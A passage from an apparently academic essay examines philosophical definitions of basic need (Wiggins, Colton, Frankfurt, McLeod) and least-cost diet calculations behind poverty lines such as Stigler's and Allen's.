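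McLeod makes the same point about needs people bring on themselves with a more contrived case. Someone swallows a poison as an experiment, because they want to need the antidote. Their desire causes the need, but once they have swallowed the poison, they will die without the antidote even if they lose interest in the experiment. A need can therefore depend causally on a desire even though the desire is no part of what the need consists in. This is the distinction between causal and definitional independence, applied to wants instead of purchases.

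This reply fails if being harmed just means not getting what one wants, because needing something "in order to avoid harm" would then depend on wants, and Flew would be right. The case for intrinsic needs therefore depends on whether harm is independent of desire, which is a separate question.

The label "instrumental" probably causes some of the trouble. Colton (2023) avoids it in *To Have a Need* and contrasts goal needs with welfare needs. A smoker needs a match because he aims to light a cigarette. Most people need a toothbrush because their lives will go worse without one. The match and the toothbrush are both means to something, so the two kinds of need must differ in their ends, which are either an aim of the person's or a certain minimum quality of life. Often a need serves both, as when someone is hungry and also wants breakfast.

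The chain of means can be long. Gasper (2007), in *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing*, combines points from Barry, Wiggins and others into a formula on which A needs S if S is necessary for N, and N is either a priority itself or necessary for one. The man with the infection might need bus fare to reach a clinic, and need the clinic to get the drug that will save his leg. Someone going to the cinema needs the same bus fare, but to satisfy a want. Both fares are instrumental in the everyday sense, but only the sick man's is a satisfier of a basic need, because it helps him avoid serious harm.

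Barry seems to be right that need is derivative. Fletcher argues that "we don't need needs-talk" because, if needs are what people must have to avoid harm, we can restate any claim about them as a claim about harm. He thinks this shows that Gillian Brock and Soran Reader are wrong to hold that moral theory must treat need as fundamental and irreducible. But a derivative notion can still be determinate. We could in principle replace "widow" with "woman whose spouse has died", but the word still picks out a definite group of people. A definition of basic need only has to pick out the right things, whether or not need is the foundation of ethics.

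### Frankfurt on needs and the will

Harry Frankfurt, in *Necessity and Desire* (1984), agreed with Barry that a thing is needed only because some end requires it. But he thought needs differ in importance, depending on how far they are up to the person who has them.

A free volitional need depends on a desire that the person could give up. If the sculptor wants marble only on a whim, he still needs it for his statue, but Frankfurt calls the need "his own concoction". A constrained volitional need depends on a desire the person cannot help having. A non-volitional need doesn't depend on desire at all. Frankfurt thought free volitional needs had no special claim on anyone, because otherwise a person could give any desire that claim by adopting it as a goal. The other two kinds can have such a claim because the person cannot escape harm by deciding to want something else.

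An addict can have at least two needs that are easy to confuse. She has a constrained volitional need because she craves the drug, suffers without it, and cannot simply decide to stop craving it. She may also be physically dependent. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures and die, even if he no longer wants to drink. He has a non-volitional need for something that will prevent the seizures, and a doctor can usually give him a sedative that works better than alcohol.

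It is less clear whether the craving alone creates a basic need. The suffering is real, and the phrase "whatever their particular goals" does not obviously rule it out, because a craving isn't exactly a goal and many addicts have the goal of quitting. But if a treatment removed the craving, the addict would lack nothing by going without the drug (leaving physical dependence aside), whereas a patient who lost the desire for antibiotics would still have the infection. A constrained volitional need therefore still depends on a want, though not one the person chose.

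The hunger striker's need for food is non-volitional, but some instrumentalists deny that he has it. Per-Erik Liss, who wrote on healthcare needs in the 1990s, said that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food. This seems wrong. A hunger strike puts pressure on a government because the striker is going without something he needs, and a prisoner who gave up chocolate would not create the same pressure. Liss could reply that most strikers need food because they hope to survive and win a concession. But this doesn't cover a striker who has stopped caring whether he lives, and his body will fail as fast as the others'. His need for food does not settle whether a prison doctor may feed him against his will.

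The easiest case is Frankfurt's own example of a patient who needs medicine. Frankfurt thought that even a patient whose illness has stabilised is harmed for as long as he lacks a cure, because the longer he is ill, the worse off he is overall. Colton points out that this leaves unclear how to count a drug that only slows a decline. That difficulty concerns harm and would arise whatever the patient wanted.

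Frankfurt's scheme also allows the sculptor a stronger claim than Miller's does. Fardell argues that some commitments are not under our control, and that what they require is a need in the full sense, even if nobody else shares them. A sculptor who could not simply decide to stop caring about his work would then really need marble. Fardell presents this as an account of what makes a life go well, and does not claim that anyone has a duty to supply the marble. Marble would still not be a basic need, because the sculptor's need for it depends on his particular commitment.

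### One meaning or several

Wiggins thought that "need" has at least two senses, one for needing a key and one for needing water, but Fletcher thinks it has only one. "Rahul is at the bank" is truly ambiguous, because he could be beside a river or in a queue for a cashier, and the two readings have nothing in common. "Hillary needs water and 2,383 delegates" is odd to say, but it isn't a pun. Many other claims fit neither of Wiggins's senses, such as "Triangles need three sides", "America needs campaign finance reform" and "Blatter needs to be punished". If each difference in use required its own sense, the list of senses would be endless. Fletcher's single meaning covers all these uses because context supplies the standard and the end. It also makes "Hillary needs 2+2=4" true, which he accepts as weird to say but harmless.

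He seems to be right about the verb, but the noun applies more narrowly. Colton describes an employee who needs firing, and observes that being fired is not a need of his. Blatter may need to be punished, but to say that he has a need for punishment suggests something about his psychology. But when Crusoe is dying of thirst, he both needs water and has a need for water. The Crusoe example comes from Shaw's *The Necessity of 'Need'*, which argues that explaining how the noun and the verb differ helps to explain what needs are. Shaw's later paper *Needs as Causes* (2024) starts from the fact that people come to harm because their needs for food, water and shelter go unmet. If needs can explain harm in this way, it is natural to think of them as conditions people are in, which a doctor could investigate without asking what anyone wants or buys.

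People also use the noun "need" for psychological drives. In the 1990s, Gasper took part in a research project on needs and wants with psychologists, economists, philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists. Most of them had been reading about needs for decades, yet they switched between needs as drives, requirements and moral priorities almost from one sentence to the next, often without noticing. Such switching makes disputes about whether needs are "real" hard to settle. For example, evidence that people lack an inborn drive for schooling doesn't show whether they come to harm without it.

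Wiggins and Fletcher disagree about how many senses "need" has, but this matters less than their disagreement might suggest. On either view, some needs depend on a goal and others do not, whether the difference lies in the end for which something is needed or in the meaning of the word. A baby, for example, needs milk but has no goals.

### What follows for independence

A mobile phone can meet all three of Miller's kinds of need. A teenager who wants to play a mobile game has an instrumental need for a phone. If advertising made him want to play, it also created the need. This holds even if he has no money and adds nothing to demand, because his need depends on what he wants. A list of basic needs that included such needs would grow whenever advertising created new wants.

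A courier needs a phone for a different reason, which is that delivery firms now hand out work through apps. He may dislike phones. His functional need exists because firms have organised production in a certain way, and it will disappear if they reorganise it, as typists' need for typewriters did. A definition of need based on roles like his would have to mention production. (David Braybrooke, whose account of needs does rely on social roles, chose very general ones such as parent and citizen.)

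If the courier loses his phone, he may also lose his income and go hungry. The phone is then an indirect satisfier of his need for food, and he would need food just as much if the courier's job did not exist. Miller's division therefore sorts people's reasons for needing things, and the same object can be needed for all three kinds of reason. To find out whether a person has a basic need for something, we have to establish whether they ultimately need it to satisfy a want, perform a role or avoid harm.

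An intrinsic need depends on neither wants nor existing roles, so it is the only one of the three that could give a definition independent of both demand and production. Such needs do not always take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Griffin's example of scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment, though the equipment would serve their health and the library only their particular aims. Griffin thinks it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment. Intrinsic needs may also be hard to detect by introspection. McLeod's *Knowledge of Need* (2011) argues against the common view that people can know their own needs by feeling them, as they can know some of their desires.

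The larger problem is still with Miller's definition. He wanted intrinsic needs to be nearly a matter of fact, so he defined them by harm, but he then defined harm by a person's plan for his life. By that definition, a man who plans his life around marble is harmed by going without it, and his need for it is as intrinsic as another man's need for an antibiotic. To distinguish the two needs, we need a definition of harm that doesn't depend on either man's plans.

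## Defining needs by harm

The best-known definition of need by harm comes from David Wiggins's *Claims of Need*, an essay from the 1980s. As McLeod recounts, Joel Feinberg had earlier offered a simpler version, that a person needs something if he will be harmed without it, and Wiggins objected that the link between lack and harm must be necessary. A man who leaves his umbrella at home and gets run over has come to harm without it, but he did not need it, because he could easily have left it behind and got home safely.

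Julio Boltvinik's encyclopedia entry *Needs* quotes the resulting definition, under which a person needs x absolutely if and only if he will come to harm without it, "whatever morally and socially acceptable variation it is possible to envisage" within the relevant period. Colton quotes more of the passage, which also requires the variations to be economically, technologically, politically and historically possible.

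Wiggins explained this with alternative futures. He considered the ways things could go from the time of the need, given the world's past and the laws of nature, and excluded futures that are unrealistic or involve unacceptable acts. A person needs x if he has it in every remaining future in which he escapes harm, and if there is at least one such future. Without the second condition, a man who will die tomorrow whatever anyone does would need a newspaper. Since he escapes harm in no future, it is trivially true that he has a newspaper in every future in which he escapes harm.

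Ruling out unacceptable acts also affects what people need. Wiggins remarked that we need money for shoes partly because we may not steal them. The man with the infected leg needs an effective antibiotic because he loses the leg in every realistic future without one.

### Grading needs

Wiggins thought some absolute needs were more pressing than others, and he compared them in five ways. The table applies these to water, insulin for someone with type 1 diabetes, and a car for someone living in a town without buses.

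| | Water | Insulin | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness: how great the harm is | Death | Death | Lost work, missed hospital visits |
| Urgency: how soon the person must have it | Within days | Within days | Usually within weeks |
| Entrenchment: how little it matters where we draw the line around realistic and acceptable alternatives | Very high | High, though a transplant frees a few people from injections | Low, because a bus route would end the need |
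| Basicness: whether laws of nature, fixed surroundings or the human constitution rule out doing without | Yes | Yes for the hormone, no for the injections | No |
| Substitutability: whether something else will do if we lower our standard of harm slightly | No | Only other kinds of insulin | Taxis, lifts or a bicycle |

Wiggins and the working definition use "basic" differently. A kidney patient who can get to dialysis only in her car will die without it, so she needs it to avoid serious harm, whatever her goals. Her need for it is not basic in Wiggins's sense, because it arises from the lack of a bus rather than from anything about human bodies. Pölzler reports that writers usually distinguish basic needs from other absolute needs by how serious the harm is and by the kind of necessity with which it arises. The car is only a satisfier by the second test.

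Wiggins made a similar point about roads in a footnote that Brandon quotes in *The Philosophy of Need*. Wiggins says that the lasting need behind calls for motorways is for access to facilities that people use often, rather than for mobility. A town could provide that access by moving the shops.

### What is possible and what is made

The words "economically" and "technologically" seem to let production back into the definition. Doctors first treated a patient with insulin in 1922. Ten years earlier, no realistic future contained the drug, so a child dying of diabetes did not need it by Wiggins's definition. (Whether people can need goods that nobody has invented is a dispute of its own.)

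What people could supply is different from what they do supply. If a government closes its country's only insulin factory, diabetics there still need insulin, because the government could reopen the factory or import the drug. *Medical need and health need* (2023) distinguishes conditions that medicine could address from those it does address in a given jurisdiction. It sets aside a definition based on the second group as too unresponsive to normative concerns. Under that definition, a health service could abolish a medical need by refusing to treat the condition.

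Economic possibility is harder to separate from output, because what a town can afford depends on how much it produces. If a rich town could run buses but doesn't, its residents do not strictly need cars, but residents of a town too poor to run buses might. The definition therefore refers to productive capacity, though not to output or purchases, and applying it to cars requires economic data. The clause makes almost no difference for water, because people cannot live without it at any level of wealth.

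By Wiggins's definition, what people need does depend on supply when supply is impossible. Suppose a famine is so severe that no realistic policy could get food to a district in time. The people there will be harmed in every realistic future, so by this definition they do not need food, which can't be right. Wiggins was mainly interested in needs that could support claims against a government, and it makes some sense to exclude claims that no government could meet. Colton notes that we can loosen the constraints on which futures count for other purposes, since someone trapped in a cave may need a miracle.

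A definition of basic need should probably loosen the limits on which futures count as possible, keeping human bodies and the laws of nature fixed but dropping the economic constraints. The more futures we allow, the fewer particular things will be present in every future where the person escapes harm. The diabetic child in 1912 would need something that does what insulin does, but not necessarily insulin. This seems to be the right result, and it reflects the distinction between needs and satisfiers.

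### Colton's objections

Colton thinks the definition has a problem beyond the choice of constraints. He imagines someone who wakes in a desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt. She needs a fire, or warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive to safety. None of these appears in every future in which she survives, so by Wiggins's definition she needs only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". Colton objects that we ordinarily say she needs the fire. People who want to distinguish needs from the things that satisfy them may accept Wiggins's result.

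Colton's other cases are harder to accept. In every possible future, including every one in which a given person escapes harm, the animals born a thousand years from now will be identical to themselves. The definition therefore implies that the person needs them to be. This is silly, but Colton's main objection is that meeting this "need" benefits nobody. A definition should guarantee that having a need met is in some way better for a person than not having it met.

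The definition also covers harm only at a single time. A woman with a painful dental appointment tomorrow will be unharmed tomorrow only if she skips it. By this definition she needs to skip it, even if the treatment would spare her months of toothache.

In another case, a man must turn a key by noon to stop a bomb going off the next day, but the key is too far away to reach him in time. To say that he needs to turn the key, Wiggins has to include futures in which it somehow arrives. But futures in which the bomb malfunctions are just as easy to imagine. If we include those too, the man can escape harm without the key and no longer needs it.

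Finally, some needs concern danger rather than certain harm. Suppose a bomb has a 70 per cent chance of going off soon. A person nearby needs to move away from it, although in some realistic futures she stays and is unharmed.

### Comparing a life with and without

Colton's own analysis compares what would happen if the person had the thing with what would happen if she didn't. She now needs something if, without it, her life from now on would

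1. be unsatisfactory for some stretch of time, and worse during that stretch than it would be with the thing, and
2. be worse in total than it would be with the thing.

Someone with an hour-long headache coming on needs a painkiller, because without it the hour would be unsatisfactory and worse than with it, and nothing later would make up for that. The dental patient does not need to skip her appointment, because skipping it would make her life worse in total. A luxury on a day that is already going well is not a need, because the day would be satisfactory without it. Drinking to forget one's troubles can also fail to be a need, even when going without it would make the present unsatisfactory and worse, if later benefits would make up for that.

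Colton thinks "satisfactory" in ordinary speech means a life that is going well, but he designed the analysis to work with other levels. A definition of basic need would have to set the level lower, since a headache is rarely a serious harm.

The comparison fits ordinary speech better than Wiggins's definition does, but it makes needs depend more on actual supply. Suppose a town could run buses but doesn't. Wiggins's definition implies that the residents don't need cars, because in some realistic futures they get around by bus. By Colton's analysis they do need cars, because a resident who gave hers up now would have no bus to take. The woman in the desert needs a green dune buggy if it is the only one around, but not if there is a red one beside it. Colton also denies that someone who needs a hammer and a nail needs the nail when no hammer is available. By the same reasoning, a diabetic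 in a village without syringes does not need a vial of insulin by itself.

The definition still refers only to how a life would go, not to production. But specific needs can appear or disappear depending on what the local shop has in stock. Only the more general need, such as the need for something to regulate blood sugar, stays the same.

To cover danger, Colton replaces the value of a stretch of life with its expected value. If a day could have the values v₁, v₂ and so on, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value is

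p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose an ordinary day is worth 8, a satisfactory one 5, and a day on which the bomb injures someone −20. If she stays near it, the expected value of her day is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 8, or −11.6. If she moves away, it is 8. Staying makes the day unsatisfactory in expectation and lowers the expected total value of her life, so she needs to move.

The definition needs another step to cover future events. Suppose that on Saturday a woman needs to get up early on Monday for a medical appointment. Saturday's expected values depend only on what has happened by then, so what she does on Monday cannot change them. Colton therefore asks whether it is highly probable on Saturday that getting up will make the required difference when Monday comes. This also explains how a need can lapse. For example, someone may need to attend a friend's wedding next week, but stop needing to if the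 couple call it off.

The analysis works well for the bomb but seems to fail for smaller risks, including some that Colton wants to cover. One of his examples is fire insurance. Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in the coming year, and that without insurance a fire would reduce the value of that year of the owner's life to −12, with no lasting effect. If her years are normally worth 8, the expected value of the year without insurance is 7.98, well above 5. No stretch of her life is then unsatisfactory in expectation, so on this analysis she does not need insurance. The obvious repair is to measure how far each possible outcome falls short of 5 before averaging. Going without insurance then has an expected shortfall of 0.017, and insurance that kept the year above 5 would reduce it to zero.

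Danger can also depend on what people know. Someone drinks one of two cups of water and then learns that one was poisoned. She will want an antidote in case it was hers. Colton says that if she drank the safe cup, she needs the antidote only relative to her goal of improving her odds, and has no welfare need for it. This is reasonable as a claim about her body, but a doctor who cannot tell which cup was poisoned should give her the antidote either way.

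### What counts as harm

Colton deliberately leaves open what makes a life go well or badly. Wiggins linked harm to the lack of a minimal level of flourishing but never quite defined it. Whether need is independent of demand depends on how one defines harm.

If harm is the frustration of preferences, a woman who has eaten last and least since childhood doesn't need more food if she doesn't want it. Economists mostly infer preferences from purchases, so this view is close to defining need by demand, though not quite the same. It also makes harm too broad. A man enraged by his neighbour's religion has a strong preference frustrated whenever the neighbour worships, so we would have to say that he needs his neighbour to stop.

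Pölzler reports that many writers define serious harm as a significant impairment of normal functioning. This definition covers the anaemic woman, but if "normal" means "usual", it may miss an infected child in a district where almost every child has worms, because that child functions as children there usually do. If "normal" means what a healthy body can do, someone has to decide which capacities matter and how much loss is serious. A laboratory can measure how far a fall in haemoglobin reduces a woman's stamina, but that measurement doesn't determine how tired she has to be before the harm counts as serious. Setting that threshold requires a further standard, which need not come from what people buy.

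One can also accept that harm is an evaluative notion. Boltvinik follows the philosopher Hilary Putnam in treating need as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. To use such a word well, a person must be able to imagine the evaluative point of view behind it. If need is such a concept, we can't reduce claims about needs to plain facts, though they could still be independent of demand.

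Brandon worries that "harm" hides disagreement. Wiggins recalled in *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2006) that he came to care about needs after seeing cost-benefit analyses of London motorways in the late 1960s. These set the vital interests of some residents against lesser benefits to a supposedly much larger number of people. Wiggins wanted to show that claims to "need" the roads were often false. Brandon replies that the planners probably meant only that life could not go on much as before without more roads, not that anyone would come to serious harm. He thinks it would be more useful to make them say what the roads were for, and then ask whether that was worth the cost. He also warns that officials can keep asking "do you really need that?" until harm means little more than death.

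Wiggins's gradings partly answer this, because they require people to say how bad a harm is and what would prevent it. But two people could accept his whole definition and still disagree about contested cases, for example if one thinks loneliness is a harm and the other doesn't.

### Putting need before harm

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, explain harm in terms of need rather than need in terms of harm. They discuss John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. If being offended counts as harm, the principle would give the state a reason to censor almost anything.

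On their account, someone harms a living thing by damaging it in a way that takes away or reduces its power to meet its needs, or by creating surroundings that interfere with that power. A jaguar with a broken tooth has suffered harm, because it hunts less well. A jaguar in a zoo may eat more regularly than a wild one, but its keepers typically harm it too, because it cannot use its ability to hunt. Mere offence does not reduce anyone's power to meet their needs, so it is not harm, however bad it may be in other ways. (For people, the account adds the powers to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life.)

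This definition of harm is circular when combined with Wiggins's definition of need. A need is whatever a person must have to avoid harm, and harm is damage to their power to get what they need. Someone who didn't already know that people need water could not learn it from these two definitions.

McLeod and colleagues avoid the circle by defining an absolute need without mentioning harm, as a need that a being has and has no power to give up. They hold that neither need nor harm can be reduced to the other, although need comes first in the order of explanation. But this definition doesn't explain what it is to have a need, and it seems to count too many things as absolute needs. An addict who cannot stop craving a drug has no power to give up her need for it, so anyone who made the drug harder for her to get might count as harming her. To exclude this case, they would have to say what makes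 a dependency a need. They say that meeting biological needs is necessary for survival and health, and that survival is not an evaluative notion, because we can know what would keep an animal alive even if its life will be wretched. Health is more difficult, because defining it again requires saying what counts as functioning properly.

We also can't simply insert their notion of harm into Wiggins's definition. Suppose a child is born with a genetic condition that prevents her thyroid from making enough hormone. Without treatment, her brain will not develop properly. On their account, the effects of a genetic condition can be harms but the condition itself cannot, even if it stops some capacities from developing, because harm requires a change in the patient or her surroundings. If the only effect is that a capacity never appears, it is unclear whether any harm occurs, yet she plainly needs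 the hormone.

Circular definitions are not always a problem. "Parent" and "child" are defined by each other, but we can still tell from a birth certificate who is the parent and who is the child. Similarly, a doctor can establish that a man will lose his leg to an infection and be unable to walk to the well, before anyone decides whether to call this harm or an unmet need. The circularity matters more to a theorist who wants to use one concept to determine what the other includes. If we explain harm by need, we cannot also use harm to work out what people need.

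### Facts and reasons

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that facts that in themselves required people to act would be unlike anything else we know of. Sceptics may suspect that needs are supposed to be facts of this kind, since a doctor can discover a patient's need, and that need also seems to give her a reason to act.

McLeod and colleagues argue that a statement of need describes how a living thing depends on something and contains no demand that anyone act. Whether someone has a reason to meet the need depends on the moral importance of the being that has it, or on that being's relation to someone with a duty of care. A gardener can therefore know that bindweed needs water and see no reason to water it, while a parent has a reason to feed a child. This account is also a reply to Barry, who thought that a need's importance came entirely from the end it served.

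The reply seems incomplete, because the end a need serves matters as well as the person who has it. A dying patient in severe pain may need fluids to survive another day. He matters as much as ever, but whether there is a reason to give him a drip depends partly on whether another day would be any good to him.

In *Knowledge of Need*, McLeod argues that people learn about needs as they learn about diseases, by inference from signs and symptoms. Knowing that someone will die without food is not in itself moral knowledge, but knowing that a child needs vitamin D to avoid rickets does seem to be knowledge of value, because it involves the idea that rickets is a harm. Both facts are equally discoverable, and hardly anyone would dispute the value judgment in the second.

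Ordinary speakers may not share the philosophers' view that needs are objective. In the surveys reported in *Broad, subjective, relative* (2023), participants strongly denied that basic needs must be objective or universal. They were divided over whether basic needs have to do with avoiding harm, and more readily connected them with flourishing. The researchers suspected that some participants were thinking of satisfiers, such as sushi or Wiener schnitzel, which vary with taste. The findings are awkward for anyone who claims only to report the everyday meaning of "basic need", but they have little bearing on whether someone will be harmed by going without something, such as whether a man with an untreated infection will lose his leg.

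A reason to meet a need can also be outweighed. Colton imagines a god who could turn one person's good year into a blissful one by letting a stranger's migraine last five minutes longer. Perhaps the god should do it, although the stranger needs relief and the other person needs nothing. Colton suspects that needs have special force because it matters more to bring a life closer to good than to improve one that is already good. He leaves open why this is so.

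People who rely on demand require a similar premise. Anyone can record that a woman will pay 5 for a bus ride, but her willingness to pay gives a council a reason to run the bus only if giving her what she wants is worthwhile. We can't observe that her wants matter, just as we can't observe that her health matters.

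## Survival as the test of a basic need

Death is the harm people are least likely to argue about. Two people can disagree over whether loneliness harms anyone, but a registrar can record a death without judging what makes a life go well. How long someone can live without water doesn't depend on taste, custom or the price of water. If basic needs were what people must have to stay alive, the definition would mention neither production nor demand. It also wouldn't require anyone to decide how tired an anaemic woman must be before the harm counts as serious.

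McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, sorts biological needs by what happens when they go unmet. An organism dies without what it needs for existence, comes to harm without what it needs for welfare, and fails to flourish without certain other things. Claims about needs become more evaluative as they move from survival towards flourishing, and he treats only claims about survival as purely empirical. Such needs also have upper limits. People need to eat, for example, but they also need to avoid overeating. By contrast, John Rawls's "primary goods", such as income and liberty, help with almost any plan of life, and supposedly nobody can have too much of them.

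### Turning survival into quantities

A standard for food energy starts from basal metabolism, the energy a body uses at rest. Nutritionists estimate it from age, sex and body size, then multiply it by a factor for physical activity. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) use factors of about 1.4 to 1.7 for light activity and 2 to 2.4 for heavy work. A woman with a basal metabolism of 1,350 kilocalories a day therefore needs about 2,000 at a factor of 1.5 and nearly 3,000 at 2.2. For whole populations, including children, Allen cites FAO calculations of 1,600 to 2,000 kilocalories per person, and an American government standard of 2,100.

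Researchers estimate protein requirements by finding the intake at which the nitrogen a person eats matches the nitrogen they excrete. WHO and FAO put the average requirement at 0.66 g a day per kilogram of body weight, and recommend a "safe level" of 0.83 g. For someone weighing 60 kg, these come to about 40 g and 50 g a day. The safe level is enough for nearly everyone, so most people could manage on less. Energy standards use the average requirement instead, because people who regularly eat more energy than they use get fat.

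Setting requirements for vitamins and minerals involves more choice. Pellagra, which can be fatal, is widespread where men get less than 7 mg of niacin a day, but the official recommendation that Allen cites is 21 mg because the higher amount contributes to better health. Calcium requirements vary with vitamin D and are lower for people who eat little protein. India's allowance for vitamin C depends partly on how food is prepared, since it assumes that cooking destroys half of the vitamin.

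Sphere, a set of shared standards for relief agencies, recommends 2.5 to 3 litres of water per person a day for drinking and food, and 7.5 to 15 litres once washing and cooking are included. For warmth, WHO recommends indoor temperatures of at least 18°C in temperate and colder climates. The fuel needed depends on how cold the winter is, how well the walls hold heat and how many people share the room. In a 2016 draft, Allen allowed 2 million British thermal units of fuel per person per year for cooking and lighting in the tropics. In the early nineteenth century, people in southern Sweden burned about 12 million and Canadians about 100 million. Yet working-class families in St Petersburg in 1907–8 used slightly less than 2 million per person, so either they were very cold or they lived closely enough together to keep each other warm.

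Nobody dies because their protein intake falls from 50 g to 49 g. Most figures for basic needs include a margin for health, work or differences between people, and someone has to decide how large that margin should be.

### Rowntree and Stigler

In *Poverty: A Study of Town Life* (1901), his survey of York, Seebohm Rowntree calculated that a couple with three children needed 21s. 8d. a week, made up of 12s. 9d. for food, 4s. for rent and 4s. 11d. for clothing, fuel and other household goods. The diet contained no fresh meat, and the budget left nothing for newspapers, tobacco or tram fares. About a tenth of the city's people lived in families that earned too little to afford even this. The budget was very harsh, but it was set above survival, because Rowntree's standard was "physical efficiency", which meant that people should be fit enough to work.

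Nutritionists then recommended various "low-cost" diets. Stigler (1945) observed in *The Cost of Subsistence* that nobody had worked out the minimum cost of the nutrients these diets were supposed to provide. He calculated it for a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds, choosing from 77 foods. Bassi (1976) compares Stigler's daily requirements, which included 3,000 kilocalories and 70 g of protein, with later allowances of 2,700 kilocalories and 56 g.

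Stigler found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at August 1939 prices. It consisted of 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. Garille (2001) compares this with the diet Stigler found for wartime prices a few years later, which cost $59.88. Pancake flour and beef liver had replaced the beans and milk, although the man's requirements were the same. Stigler found both diets by trial and reasoning. Mathematicians later used the simplex method, a procedure for solving problems of this kind, to show that the cheapest possible diet in 1939 cost $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's.

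Stigler wrote of his minimum-cost diets, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." People who spend more than the minimum are paying for taste, variety and custom, even when nutritionists call their diet cheap.

### A diet of grain and beans

We can see how the calculation works with just two foods. (Wallingford and Masters (2025) teach it with maize, beans and squash.) Suppose a person requires at least 2,000 kilocalories and 50 g of protein a day. In 100 g of grain there are 350 kilocalories and 8 g of protein, and in 100 g of beans there are 340 kilocalories and 22 g. Grain costs 1 per 100 g and beans cost p. If the person eats x hundred grams of grain and y hundred grams of beans, the problem is to make

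x + py

as small as possible while keeping

350x + 340y ≥ 2,000 and 8x + 22y ≥ 50

with neither x nor y below zero.

Let beans cost 2. If energy were the only requirement, the cheapest diet would be 571 g of grain for 5.71, but this would leave the person about 4 g short of protein. Eating 625 g of grain would provide enough protein, at a cost of 6.25. Swapping a little of the grain for beans is cheaper. Solving the two requirements as equations gives about 542 g of grain and 30 g of beans, at a cost of 6.02.

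If the price of beans falls to 0.9, they become a cheaper source of energy than grain, as well as a cheaper source of protein. The person should then eat only beans.

| Price of beans | Grain | Beans | Energy (kcal) | Protein | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 588 g | 2,000 | 129 g | 5.29 |
| 2 | 542 g | 30 g | 2,000 | 50 g | 6.02 |
| 3 | 625 g | none | 2,188 | 50 g | 6.25 |

The mixture is cheapest whenever beans cost between about 0.97 and 2.75 times as much as grain. The requirements are the same in every row, and prices change only the satisfier. Someone who saw only what people bought might think that those in the first row needed beans and those in the last row needed grain. Prices also affect who can meet the requirements. A person with 5.50 a day can afford an adequate diet when beans cost 0.9, but not when they cost 2.

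The diet also depends on which protein threshold we choose. If we used the average requirement of 40 g instead of the safe level, the 571 g of grain would be enough by itself at a bean price of 2, and the diet would contain no beans. Nobody could live on any of these diets indefinitely, because dried grain and beans contain almost no vitamin C.

### Allen's poverty lines

Allen calculated least-cost diets for 20 countries at 2011 prices, as the food part of his poverty lines. At first, the diets had to meet a single requirement, 1,700 kilocalories a day. A least-cost diet never needs more foods than it has requirements, so each country's diet consisted of one food. In 12 countries it was a cereal or flour, and in the other eight it was vegetable oil, about a cup a day. A population living on oil alone would die out, so counting only calories fails even as a test of survival.

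He then required 2,100 kilocalories, 50 g of protein and 34 g of fat. The diets that met these requirements still contained no vitamin B12 and hardly any vitamin C, and those based on white rice or unenriched wheat flour had so little niacin or thiamine that people would risk pellagra or beriberi. His preferred "basic" diet adds India's recommended allowances of iron, folate, thiamine, niacin and vitamins C and B12. Fish or milk is usually the cheapest source of B12, and cabbage or cassava is usually the cheapest source of vitamin C. When he added six more vitamins and minerals, the Chinese diet came to 763 kg of food a year, far more than poor people eat.

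According to the American Economic Association's *Reconsidering the poverty line* (2017), a poverty line based on the basic diet averages $2.63 a day in developing countries, compared with the World Bank's $1.90. By this measure, poverty is much more common than the Bank reports, especially in Asia.

Francisco Ferreira replied in the World Bank's *Global poverty today, the 1908 winter in St. Petersburg, and ‘controversy bias’* that diets meeting only the calorie, protein and fat requirements would have given an average of $1.88, so the extra poverty comes from the vitamins and minerals. The official allowances for these do not mark the boundary between life and death, or even between good and bad health. Allen's draft had included a "reduced basic" diet with half the allowances of iron, folate, thiamine and niacin, and its average cost matched the Bank's line almost exactly. At the time,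 Allen called his method a new basis for that line, but the published article leaves this diet out.

Ferreira also thought the non-food budgets were arbitrary. Allen allows each person three square metres of housing and prices it mostly in the poor districts of large cities, although most very poor people live in the countryside. He adjusts for climate by comparing workers in St Petersburg in 1907–8 with cotton-mill workers in Bombay in 1921–2, and assumes both groups were equally deprived. Comparing other workers in other years might have given a different cost for keeping warm.

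These criticisms seem right, but Ferreira's alternative has the same weakness. He would average the poverty lines of the poorest countries, because they know best what poverty means for them. But Ravallion (2019), in *On Measuring Global Poverty*, observes that virtually all national lines in developing countries are based on official nutritional requirements. An average of these lines therefore still depends on the choice of requirement, but makes that choice harder to see.

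The American Economic Association reports that Ravallion's doubts about least-cost diets extend to poor countries, because he thinks people there may find unfamiliar foods just as socially unacceptable. Allen replied that people facing starvation would change what they eat, and that his poverty lines are nearly always higher than the World Bank's. The higher lines do little to answer Ravallion, since a diet can be both unfamiliar and expensive. The argument about starvation is more plausible, though it concerns what people would put up with to stay alive.

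How Allen chose his requirements matters more for the question of independence. He based the figure of 1,700 kilocalories partly on surveys of what Indians eat. The poorest tenth consumed about 1,450, which he thought too low to sustain a population, so he used the figure for the next tenth. He preferred the basic diet partly because it resembled what poor people ate. In 11 developing countries, average food consumption in 1961 weighed only 14 per cent more than the basic diet, while in the richest countries it weighed nearly three times as much. He concluded that the choices of the poor help to define the poverty line.

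This also uses consumption as evidence of need. If a population has lived on a certain diet for generations, the diet must be enough for survival. But it doesn't follow that people need everything in it, or that they are healthy. The match between calculated and actual diets can also depend on small price differences. In the 2016 draft, Allen found that a 1 per cent rise in the price of maize flour in China would switch the calculated diet from maize to rice, at almost no extra cost.

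A poverty line of this kind also leaves out needs that do not distinguish poor people from rich ones. Allen omits iodine and vitamin D because getting enough depends mainly on where people live, but people still need both. Some needs are met without anyone buying or making anything. Indian nutritionists found little B12 deficiency among people who eat almost entirely plants, and suspected that these people got the vitamin from a polluted environment.

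### Survival for how long?

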